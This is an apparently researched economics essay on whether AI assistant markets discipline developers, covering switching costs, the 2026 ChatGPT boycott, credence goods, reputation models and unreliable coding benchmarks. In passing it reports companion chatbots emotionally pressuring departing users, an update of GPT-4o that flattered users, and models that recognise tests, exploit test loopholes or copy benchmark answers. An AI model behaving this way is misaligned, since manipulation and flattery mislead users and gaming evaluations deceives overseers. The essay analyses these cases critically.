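Staying in the market is even harder than entering it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, another young developer, as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra suspect that such deals reflected a realisation that the market could support only a few developers. The threat of new entrants therefore puts some pressure on the leading developers, but much less than the theory requires for that threat to substitute for actual rivals.

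Running other people's open-weight models comes much closer to the theory. Any company with enough chips can download a model and sell access to it, then switch the chips to another model if the price falls. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter each had at least ten companies selling access. But Demirer and colleagues found surprisingly large price differences between companies running the same model.

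### Rivals that behave alike

All these measures are based on sellers, prices or abilities, but a customer may care about something else, such as whether a developer trains its models on private conversations. Suppose ten developers each have a tenth of the market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 10 × 10² = 1,000, which is low by antitrust standards. If nine of the ten train on private conversations, a customer who objects has only one possible supplier and faces an effective index of 10,000. If all ten do, the customer can only switch to another developer that does the same, like the dissatisfied customers Hirschman described.

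New developers sometimes compete on conduct. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they disagreed with OpenAI's increasingly commercial direction. But building a frontier model costs so much that few people who object to how developers behave can start their own company.

Open-weight models give customers more choice over who runs a model than over how it behaves. More than 20 companies may run the same model, and they differ in price, speed, nationality and what they do with customers' data, so a customer with privacy concerns can choose among them. But switching companies will not help a customer who dislikes the model's answers, or how its developer trained it, unless the new company runs a retrained version.

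## Can users leave an AI developer that serves them badly?

A dissatisfied ChatGPT user can open a competing chatbot in a browser tab, usually without paying. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an appeal that puts the switching time at ten seconds and the cost at "essentially zero". Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports this. People readily try other assistants, but many keep the old one too, and ChatGPT's audience was about as large after a well-publicised boycott as before it.

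### Cheap at first, expensive later

Leaving an AI service is hard mostly because of what the customer has to leave behind. The economist Paul Klemperer, who built the standard models of switching costs in the 1980s and 1990s, showed that sellers attract new customers, often at a loss, and then profit from them once they are locked in. This is why printer makers sell printers cheaply and charge high prices for ink. *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey by Joseph Farrell and Klemperer, calls the pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs".

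Suppose two sellers each spend *c* a year on serving a customer, and a customer who changes seller loses *s*. In the second year the rival won't sell for less than *c*, so the present seller can charge up to *c* + *s* before the customer leaves. A new customer is therefore worth *s* in later profit, and sellers compete this profit away in advance by charging newcomers only *c* − *s*. Over the two years the customer pays

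(*c* − *s*) + (*c* + *s*) = 2*c*,

which is what they would have paid if switching were free. If *c* is 10 and *s* is 6, they pay 4 and then 16.

Lock-in does more damage when the seller exploits it by lowering quality. Suppose the price stays at 10 in the second year, but the seller changes the service in a way that saves the seller 1 and makes the service worth 5 less to the customer. The customer stays, because leaving would cost 6. Sellers who expect this extra profit may compete to pass it on to new customers, but each customer would still gain at most 1 and lose 5. Developers of free chatbots may find this tempting, because users would notice a new charge at once but might put up with more ads or looser handling of their data.

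Farrell and Klemperer conclude that competition for new customers sometimes makes up for lock-in, but that lock-in more often weakens competition. A seller that has to offer everyone the same terms can't exploit its old customers without putting off new ones, so it has reason to treat both well while new ones are plentiful.

AI assistants are still in that stage. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) presents research by marketing professor Daniel McCarthy and three co-authors, who think today's rapid growth and abundant capital are temporary and that OpenAI will eventually have to turn its free users into paying ones. OpenAI has already introduced ads and Anthropic has tightened its usage caps, though the cost of computing may explain both moves better than lock-in does.

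### What holds AI users in place

An assistant that remembers a user's job, allergies and half-finished novel gives more useful answers than one without that information. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, lists conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files among the things that build up with use and make switching harder.

Integration with other products also makes users less likely to switch. Google has put Gemini into Android, Gmail and Docs. About 81% of Gemini's users are on Android devices, compared with 70% of ChatGPT's and 61% of Claude's, according to Sensor Tower app data cited in Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*. Some users did not choose their assistant. Zou found that only 28% of people on a paid plan for Microsoft's Copilot had bought it themselves. The rest had it through an employer or school, which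 would have to decide to leave.

Companies that build software on a model face a different obstacle to switching. They write long instructions, or prompts, and adjust them until the model behaves as they want. Another model may respond differently to the same prompts, so a company that switches has to test everything again. This may be one reason customers on OpenRouter kept using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Claude 4 Sonnet arrived at the same price with better benchmark scores. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to differences that the benchmarks miss, but the need to retest would produce the same pattern, and it would discourage a move between developers even more.

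It is hard to tell whether users stay with an assistant out of habit or because they are satisfied with it. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked users to rate their assistants out of five. ChatGPT averaged 4.16 among people whose first AI model it was, and 2.82 among those who had come to it from another model. The paper suggests that people judge later assistants against the first one they used. But people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have left before the survey, which would also raise the average among those who remained.

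Some users become attached to a particular model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyses 57,419 posts from the movement to keep GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI was retiring. Nearly half of the posts contained an explicit demand. In about 20% of those, users asked for more control over which model they use, including the right to refuse a move to another one. The posts come from people who cared enough to campaign, so they can't show how common such attachment is. Users who wanted GPT-4o back couldn't get it from a competitor, because OpenAI never published its parameters, so they had more to gain from complaining to OpenAI than from leaving.

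### How many people use more than one assistant?

Using two or more competing suppliers at once, which economists call multi-homing, makes a threat to leave more believable. A customer who already knows a second assistant has done some of the work of switching before any dispute begins.

In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants and weighted the answers to match the wider population of users. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. In the past month, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini. Those figures add up to 163%, so at least 63% had used both.

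Four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of work. Users counted toward the 43% if they named different main assistants for at least two of six kinds of task, such as coding, creative work or personal advice. Most users did not meet this test, even though it is fairly generous: someone who uses Claude for coding and ChatGPT for everything else passes.

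Lock-in explains only part of this. People who mainly used Gemini were the least likely to spread their tasks around, at 38%, yet they also gave switching costs the lowest rating as a reason for their choice, 2.9 out of 5. Apparently, many of them could leave easily but did not particularly want to. Zou, who works at the marketing-software company Profound, acknowledges that the survey cannot show how much of people's loyalty comes from habit and how much from a good fit.

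Users can also switch assistants for just one task. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding, close to ChatGPT's 39%, despite its small overall share. A developer that loses only the coding work learns more about what went wrong than one that loses whole accounts, which partly offsets the vagueness Hirschman saw in exit. But two thirds of ChatGPT's users in the survey were on free plans. When one of them leaves, OpenAI loses a possible future subscriber and someone to show ads to, but no subscription revenue.

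*Beyond Benchmarks* seems to show a much more mobile market. Of 170 users who gave complete answers, 82% had used at least two assistants and 53% at least three, and Awan and colleagues call switching costs negligible. Part of the difference comes from the question. They asked which assistants people had used in the past six months, which is close to Zou's question about trying a second one, and the two surveys' results for those questions agree almost exactly. The samples also differ. Awan and colleagues recruited in late 2025 through Reddit and professional networks, and four in five of their respondents used AI every day and more than a quarter were software developers. They also inferred low switching costs from the number of assistants people used and did not measure those costs directly.

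A survey asked paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Of the 69 who answered, 14 said they would move to a competitor, 10 would stop using AI tools and 15 would take a cheaper plan. As a rough estimate from the critical-loss formula, the increase would reduce OpenAI's profit if more than 25 / (25 + 50), or a third, of subscribers left. This assumes that OpenAI keeps half the subscription price after running costs. The 24 who said they would leave make up 35%, just over the threshold before counting the downgrades. However, people often overstate how they would react to a hypothetical change, and a price rise is much easier to notice than a decline in quality.

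Business customers, too, often rely mainly on one AI model even when they use several. Demirer and colleagues found that among companies buying AI through Microsoft's Azure cloud, the share using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of the companies with several models put over 90% of their usage on just one. They conclude that most were experimenting with the others, although a substantial minority used a second model for at least 15% of their work.

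These figures count models, and almost all widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI. A company that used two OpenAI models therefore counted as multi-homing even though it depended on a single developer, while one that also bought Claude through Amazon would have appeared to use only OpenAI. The data can't show how many companies had a second developer as a backup.

A company that gives a second AI developer only 5% of its work may still have a useful alternative to its main developer, because it has already signed a contract, connected the software and learned roughly how well the second model does the job. Market discipline depends on how quickly the company could move the other 95%, which is hard to judge from usage shares at a time when customers have little reason to switch.

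### The boycott of ChatGPT

A more direct test came at the end of February 2026, when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic for refusing to loosen its limits on military use of Claude, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. QuitGPT, a campaign that had started in January, urged people to cancel ChatGPT. Many of those who joined were objecting on behalf of other people to something that would not affect the service they themselves received. Customers seldom leave in large numbers for that reason.

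Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app about four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before, a rise of 295% (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). From then until 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times the previous month's level. Sensor Tower also estimated that American downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday.

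Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls, so it is hard to tell from the percentages how many people left. If one user in a thousand removes the app on a normal day, an extra eight in a thousand, or less than 1%, would remove it over four days at three times that rate. People who delete the app can also keep using the website, and deleting it does not cancel a subscription.

The number of active users changed less. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but this left them only 2% below their level at the start of the week. Much of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on the Monday.

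Claude gained far more visibly. It rose from 124th in Apple's American app store in late January to first on 28 February, as Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) also reported. On 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But app-store rankings mainly reflect recent downloads, so an app can top the chart with far fewer users than its competitor. According to Lee, ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

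The ChatGPT boycott campaign's own figures count people who shared its message as well as people who cancelled, so they would include someone who shared a post and kept paying. *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (Farrant, 2026) reported a claim that more than 1.5 million people had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message or signed up on the website. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* later gave a figure of 2.5 million for people who had cancelled, pledged to stop or shared the news. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* later put the count at four million, which the campaign attributed to signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data".

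MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reports the stronger claim that 1.5 million of the 2.5 million had cancelled paid plans. This is hard to reconcile with Farrant's article, which gives 1.5 million as the total for every kind of action. Even if the claim were true, the direct damage would have been modest. Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts ChatGPT's paying subscribers at roughly 50 million and OpenAI's 2026 revenue target at about $30 billion. Losing 1.5 million subscribers at $20 a month would cost $360 million a year, or 1.2% of the target. The 2.5 million people in the wider count are about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

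Claude's gains lasted well beyond the protest. Its share of daily users among the top seven chatbot apps rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March, according to the April edition of *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from Apptopia, another app-data company. The May edition put Claude's American share at 13.1% in April, up from 1.5% in January, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1% over the same months.

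The boycott may not have caused all of this. ChatGPT's share fell in March for the fourth month in a row, so the decline began before the Pentagon deal. Alberto notes that ChatGPT's share of the American mobile market had already dropped from 69% to 45% during 2025. Seema Shah of Sensor Tower attributes Claude's growth more to demand from professionals, researchers and software developers than to any single event.

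ChatGPT's market share also fell while its number of users grew. According to Sensor Tower figures in Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*, ChatGPT's monthly users worldwide rose from 1.05 billion in December 2025 to 1.11 billion in May 2026, while Claude's rose from 60 million to 245 million. McCarthy said that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" just after the boycott and that the publicity drew new people to AI assistants in general. He was commenting on events after the period covered by his own study, whose data end in December 2025.

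Many of Claude's new users probably never left ChatGPT. The share of Claude users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots June 2026* (2026). If most of the newcomers had left ChatGPT, that share should have fallen. The boycott drew away few of OpenAI's existing customers, but it may have slowed the company's growth, which OpenAI has reason to care about because it has promised its investors growth. The boycott may also have helped give millions of people a second assistant, which makes it easier for them to leave next time.

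If many more users had left, other developers might also have been unable to serve them all. Anthropic tightened its usage caps in the spring because demand had outgrown its computing capacity.

### Making it harder or easier to go

Developers can build chatbots that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) tested six companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners. An AI model posed as a user, chatted for a while and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, the chatbot responded with emotional pressure in about 37% of cases on average (43% in an early version of the paper). For example, it might make the user feel guilty, hint at a secret it was about to share, or carry on as though the user had not said goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing, did none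 of this, so the behaviour is not inherent to the technology.

The researchers then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones increased activity after people said goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance more than enjoyment. These results concern ending a conversation, which is a much smaller step than abandoning an app. The pressure also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling. A developer that looks only at session length could miss this and keep using a tactic that drives customers away.

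A developer that wants to win customers from others, by contrast, has an interest in making switching easier. Around the time of the boycott, Anthropic promoted a tool for bringing memories into Claude from another assistant. The user asks the old assistant to write out what it knows about them and pastes the answer into Claude. The other developer doesn't have to agree to this, and it removes one of the main obstacles to switching for people whose assistant knows a lot about them. The tool can't carry over connections to other software, and the summary may leave things out. Lee mentions the tool alongside a rise in Claude's subscription revenue but has no data on how many people used it.

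The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to obtain, in a format that other software can read, the personal data they have given a company. Regulators interpret this to include data that a service records about a person's activity, but not what it infers about the person. A user can therefore ask for their conversations, but a developer may be able to withhold the profile its assistant has drawn from them, which could be the part most useful to a new assistant.

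The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, goes further for "data processing services", a category lawmakers wrote with cloud computing in mind. A provider must let a customer move to a competitor after at most two months' notice and must normally complete the transfer within 30 days. From January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. The Act defines these services as on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, including software that runs in the cloud, that customers can scale up or down with little help from the provider. The Act probably covers a company that rents a model through a cloud platform. It is less clear whether it covers an ordinary chatbot subscription, because the subscriber receives answers and has hardly any computing resources to manage.

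Where the Act does apply, it covers the customer's inputs, outputs and related data but protects the provider's trade secrets. Only providers of basic computing infrastructure have to help customers get equivalent results from the new service. A company leaving an AI developer could take its stored prompts and records but would still have to test whether the prompts work on another model.

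## Can buyers tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one?

Customers who are free to leave an AI developer will leave only if they notice a problem. Anyone can spot a slow chatbot within minutes, but other faults stay hidden for years, and even the developer may not know about some of them.

Economists classify products by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as chairs, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, such as restaurant meals, which a buyer can judge only by using them. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which a buyer can't judge even after using them. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, because a patient who recovers can't tell whether the appendix was diseased.

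An AI system has search, experience and credence qualities. Price and speed are search qualities, since buyers can look up the price and measure the speed in a free trial. Accuracy is an experience quality for a programmer who can run the code a model writes. It is closer to a credence quality for someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together, because people usually ask such questions when they don't know the answer. Users also have to trust the developer on how it handles their data and how likely its system is to fail disastrously. Flattery is harder to classify, because users experience it directly but many of them enjoy it.

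### When users like the wrong thing

Competition should work best for accuracy that users can check. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, model a market in which each user chooses a provider that predicts correctly for them, picking at random if several do. With two providers, each one's market share is the share of users that only it gets right plus half the share that both get right.

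Suppose one provider's model predicts accurately for 60% of users. If a second provider copies it, each gets 30% of users and the other 40% go unserved. The second provider could instead offer a model that is accurate for only 50% of users, including 30% whom the first gets wrong. It would then get those 30% plus half of the 20% whom both models get right, for a market share of 40%, and 90% of users would get an accurate prediction from at least one provider. In Einav and Rosenfeld's experiments, a few providers were enough to serve as many users as possible.

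This result depends on users knowing which provider is right for them. If they instead choose the provider that agrees with them, the same calculation applies, and a provider gains by finding people whose opinions no other provider flatters.

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o and ChatGPT began to praise almost anything users wrote. People posted screenshots of it admiring absurd business ideas and congratulating a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. On 2 May, it explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which had probably weakened the influences that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the model did well on the standard tests and the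 users who tried it seemed to like it.

Users' complaints got this fault corrected quickly, but it was unusually blatant. Milder flattery might have pleased the same users without prompting any of them to take screenshots. Ratings also come too early to be a good guide, because a user can approve of a chatbot's praise for a bad plan months before the plan fails.

Test scores may not reveal that a model is unsafe either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer or more empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as the more reliable models on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A buyer who looked only at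 those scores would have had no reason to avoid the warmer models, and one who tried both kinds might well have preferred them.

### What use cannot reveal

In principle, customers can find out before signing up whether a chatbot's developer trains on conversations, because developers publish privacy policies. But in Zou's survey of American users, roughly 60% did not know whether their own assistant's developer did, even though more than 80% were concerned about how developers used their conversations.

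Zou counted how many of five protective measures each person had used, such as deleting their history or using temporary chats. People who knew the training policy had used 0.34 more of them, other things being equal, which was the largest single effect. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with another 0.17 measures, so the most worried people would have used about 0.68 more than the least worried. Zou therefore overstates the result in concluding that protective behaviour depends on knowledge and not on concern. Knowledge may also result from protective behaviour, because people who look for privacy settings are likely to learn the policy.

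Customers can't tell from reading the policy whether the developer follows it. Using the product doesn't help much either, although people seem to trust an assistant more once they use it. Among people who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou describes this trust as earned through use, but acknowledges that trusting people may be more likely to become users. People who use Claude learn about its answers but almost nothing about how Anthropic stores their conversations. A good product can therefore lead people to trust its developer on matters they can't judge by using it.

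When Zou asked people to choose between hypothetical plans, they valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, and keeping the conversations out of training at only $2.97. Subscribers can't check whether anyone is reading their conversations. This preference might also make buyers less likely to choose a developer that takes more care to protect outsiders, since having staff read suspicious conversations is one way to catch misuse.

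Experience is least informative about rare disasters. If an AI agent makes a ruinous mistake once in 100,000 tasks, a customer who gives it 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no such mistake, so a clean record barely distinguishes this agent from a perfectly safe one. The customer would need about 300,000 tasks without a ruinous mistake to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000.

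A developer can run far more trials than a customer, but Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. An AI model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, whose engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise an emissions test. Even an honest developer may therefore pass on a misleading result.

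### Lemons and reputations

Buyers' ignorance also affects which products are on sale. George Akerlof explained why in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), "lemon" being American slang for a bad used car. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a carefully tested AI agent and 40 for a careless one, and developers can provide them for 80 and 30. Both could then be sold at a profit. But if buyers can't tell them apart, and half the agents on sale are carefully tested, buyers will pay no more than the average value of 70. Careful developers would lose at least 10 on every sale, so they leave the market. Once buyers realise that only careless agents remain, they will pay no more than 40.

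The careful developers can stay in business if at least two thirds of the agents on sale are careful, because the average value is then at least 80. Below that share, each careful developer that leaves lowers the average further, which makes it harder for the remaining careful developers to stay.

In Akerlof's market the seller owns a car that is already good or bad, but an AI developer decides how much to spend on testing, so it can also respond to buyers' ignorance by taking less care. Akerlof discussed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names. AI developers offer some guarantees. Microsoft, for example, promises to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its Copilot assistants produce, so those customers have less need to know what was in the training data. But a company that guarantees against a catastrophe can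 pay for losses only up to what the company is worth.

A brand name can help because a seller loses future sales if customers discover it cheated them. In 1981, Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out when this threat is enough to keep a seller honest. A simple version of their argument follows.

Suppose a seller can save *s* by cheating on quality for one period. Customers find out with probability *d*, and the seller then loses a profit of *R* in every later period. Let *δ* (a number below 1) be what a unit of money next period is worth to the seller today. The later profits are then worth

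*δR* + *δ*²*R* + *δ*³*R* + … = *δR* / (1 − *δ*).

Honesty pays if the saving is no greater than this loss times the chance of suffering it:

*s* ≤ *d* × *δR* / (1 − *δ*), which means *R* ≥ *s*(1 − *δ*) / (*δd*).

Let *s* be 10 and *δ* be 0.9. If customers are certain to find out, a profit of 1.1 per period is enough to keep the seller honest. If they have a one in ten chance of finding out, the profit must be 11, and if the chance is one in fifty, it must be about 56.

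When a fault is rarely discovered, it takes a large profit to deter a seller from cheating, and fierce price competition removes that profit. A seller that only just covers its costs has no profit to lose if it is caught cheating. Some customers who pay several times more for a closed model than for an apparently equal open-weight one may do so because they think the company selling it has a reputation to protect.

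The hope of future profit can also lead a developer that loses money today to behave well. This incentive is weaker for a company that might not survive. If the seller in the example had a 50% chance of closing before the next period, *δ* would fall to 0.45, and the profit needed at a 10% chance of discovery would rise from 11 to about 122.

The formula assumes discovery costs the seller all of its later profit, but most ChatGPT users stayed through a widely reported boycott. If discovery cost a developer only a tenth of that profit, *R* would have to be ten times as large.

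The formula also leaves out the size of the harm. If a fault that does a billion dollars of damage and one that does a trillion would both put the seller out of business, the seller has no more reason to avoid the larger one. Reputation therefore protects least against the rare, enormous failures that people fear most from AI.

### Customers who stop checking

A fault is more likely to come to light if customers look for it, and customers who can't leave have less reason to look. Burnat and Davidson (2026) build a model around this idea in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*.

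A developer sells an AI system to a business. The developer decides how easy the system will be to audit and how much effort to put into preventing harm, which Burnat and Davidson call mitigation. The business then decides how closely to monitor it. Closer monitoring makes harm more likely to leave evidence, which the business can use to seek compensation and a regulator can use to impose a penalty.

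Lock-in weakens this process because a business that can't credibly threaten to leave gains less from any evidence it finds, so it monitors less. The developer then expects fewer penalties and does less to prevent harm. It still makes the system as easy to audit as buyers require, but no easier, since more openness would cost money and make penalties more likely. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, because the developer meets the visible requirement while doing too little to prevent harm.

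In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% minus the reduction from the developer's mitigation, so a mitigation level of 0.60 eliminates it and is also the best level for society. A business with a switching cost of 1 can use half of the recourse it would have if leaving were free, and a business with a switching cost of 9 can use only a tenth.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit | Monitoring | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
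|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Easier switching and audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0% |

Rules on data portability could make switching easier. With easier switching, the business monitors more than three times as much, and the chance of harm falls by about a quarter. Adding a strong independent audit removes the harm, and the business stops monitoring because there is nothing left to find.

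Burnat and Davidson's equations show that the audit alone would have achieved the final result in the table. In this example, an audit strength of 0.42 eliminates the harm however locked in the business is, because the audit deters the developer whether or not the customer is watching. The table has no row for an audit without easier switching, so readers could mistakenly credit both reforms with the result.

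Mandatory incident reports also reach the regulator without depending on the customer. In the model, they increase mitigation directly, but only to the extent that usable reports arrive and lead to penalties. Making the developer liable for the harm itself has a similar effect and doesn't depend on evidence that the developer controls.

These results come from a model and are not evidence of how anyone behaves. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. Their model has only one developer, and its customers ignore any openness beyond the minimum they require, so it can't show whether a rival could win business by being easier to audit. It also leaves out reputation. The model is optimistic, though, in assuming that the business can see how much mitigation the developer has done and lacks only proof, because real buyers often have neither the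 information nor the proof.

### What developers disclose

Some developers are much more open than others. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on 100 kinds of disclosure, such as where they got their training data and whether they report misuse. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave IBM 95 out of 100, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney 14 each.

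IBM clearly went beyond any minimum. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored considerably higher than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions. This is the best sign in the index that buyers can make a developer more open. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one, much like the developer in Burnat and Davidson's model.

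The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline in openness. The researchers changed the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter standards for several of them. They also scored some secretive companies for the first time. A few companies did become less open. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training in 2024, but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues do not expect current market forces to improve disclosure in many of the weakest areas.

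A high score in the index shows that a developer has published more about its model, not that the model is safe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades developers on safety itself. None got more than a C+ in its latest index, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Buyers who trust these grades could use them to avoid the worst developers, but not to find a good one. The evaluators also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments.

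Incident counts are even less useful for choosing between developers. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Some of the rise probably reflects wider use of AI. Without knowing how often people used each system, a buyer can't tell whether a developer has many incidents because it is careless or because many people use its systems.

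### Faulty tests

Buyers of coding models ought to be unusually well informed, since they are often experts and can run the code. Yet the best-known public tests of these models have turned out to be unreliable. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024, tests whether models can fix problems from real software projects. Developers widely quoted its results when they released new models. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned it because of contamination, meaning that test material had entered models' training data, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

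OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, based on a separate audit of the whole set. Some tests accepted an answer only if it gave a piece of code the same name as the original programmers had, which a model could know only by guessing or by having seen the solution. The ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

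Faults like these can make a worse model look better. Suppose a fifth of the tasks can't be solved from the instructions alone. A model that uses only those instructions can score at most 80%, so one that scores 90% has probably seen some of the answers. A buyer who picked the higher-scoring model would be choosing it for having memorized or copied answers. Buyers can't correct for this, because Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

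Outsiders and OpenAI did find the faults, but by then buyers had relied on the first test for a year and a half. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can also misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Errors in safety cases may take even longer to find, because customers soon notice when code fails but may use a system with a rare dangerous fault for years without seeing anything wrong.

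### Outside evaluators and who pays them

Third parties could judge safety for customers who can't judge it themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators as part of a wider proposal to pace AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and could, with enough access, examine unreleased models, training records and failures that the developer would rather not disclose. The evaluator could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work, which would help when a model can recognise tests. Outsiders rarely get such access. In research cited by Burnat and Davidson, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that questioning a model from outside is not enough for a rigorous audit. According to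 Bengio and colleagues, external checks on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardised audits exist.

Evaluators could make reputation work better by raising the chance of discovery. In the earlier example, raising it from one in fifty to one in ten reduced the profit needed to make honesty worthwhile from 56 to 11. But this helps only if the findings reach people who can act on them. An evaluator that must keep its findings confidential may help a well-meaning developer correct mistakes, but customers will know no more than before. Some details need to stay secret, such as how to get a model to help with a weapon, but the evaluator could still publish an overall judgement and say whether the developer refused it access.

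Customers then need some way to judge the evaluator, because its report is a credence good too. Passing a dangerous model may bring the evaluator another contract, and nobody may discover the mistake for years, if ever. Reputation therefore constrains the evaluator, like the developer, only if customers learn of its mistakes. Credit rating agencies and New York's emissions testers had similar reasons to please the companies and drivers who paid them. Paying embedded evaluators less directly might not remove the pressure if the developer could still end the arrangement, and evaluators who work alongside the developer's staff every day may also come to share their views.

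An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that changing the terms on which auditors work can make a large difference. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of chimney smoke than one of an AI model's rare failures.

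AI developers could pay into a similar fund, with an independent body choosing the evaluators and checking some of their work. Random assignment would offer less protection than it did in Gujarat, because there are so few frontier developers and qualified evaluators that the same ones would keep working together. Governments could pay for the evaluations instead. The EU's AI Office already has legal powers to demand information from developers and evaluate their models, though it needs enough skilled staff to use these powers well.

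Customers have the clearest interest in honest results, but each may wait for another to pay for an evaluation and publish it, because the rest can then read it free. An insurer has a stronger reason to pay for a thorough evaluation, since it loses money if it underestimates the risk. If its policy covered the developer's liability to outsiders, it would care about harm to them as well as to customers. But any policy would have a limit, and the insurer would have less reason to investigate catastrophic losses above it.

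## Who can bargain with an AI developer?

A ChatGPT subscriber who dislikes OpenAI's terms can only accept them or leave, but OpenAI has to take it seriously when a government department, a chip supplier or several hundred engineers acting together ask for different terms. If parties with this countervailing power demanded safer conduct, they would also protect customers who can't judge an AI system and bystanders who never bought one.

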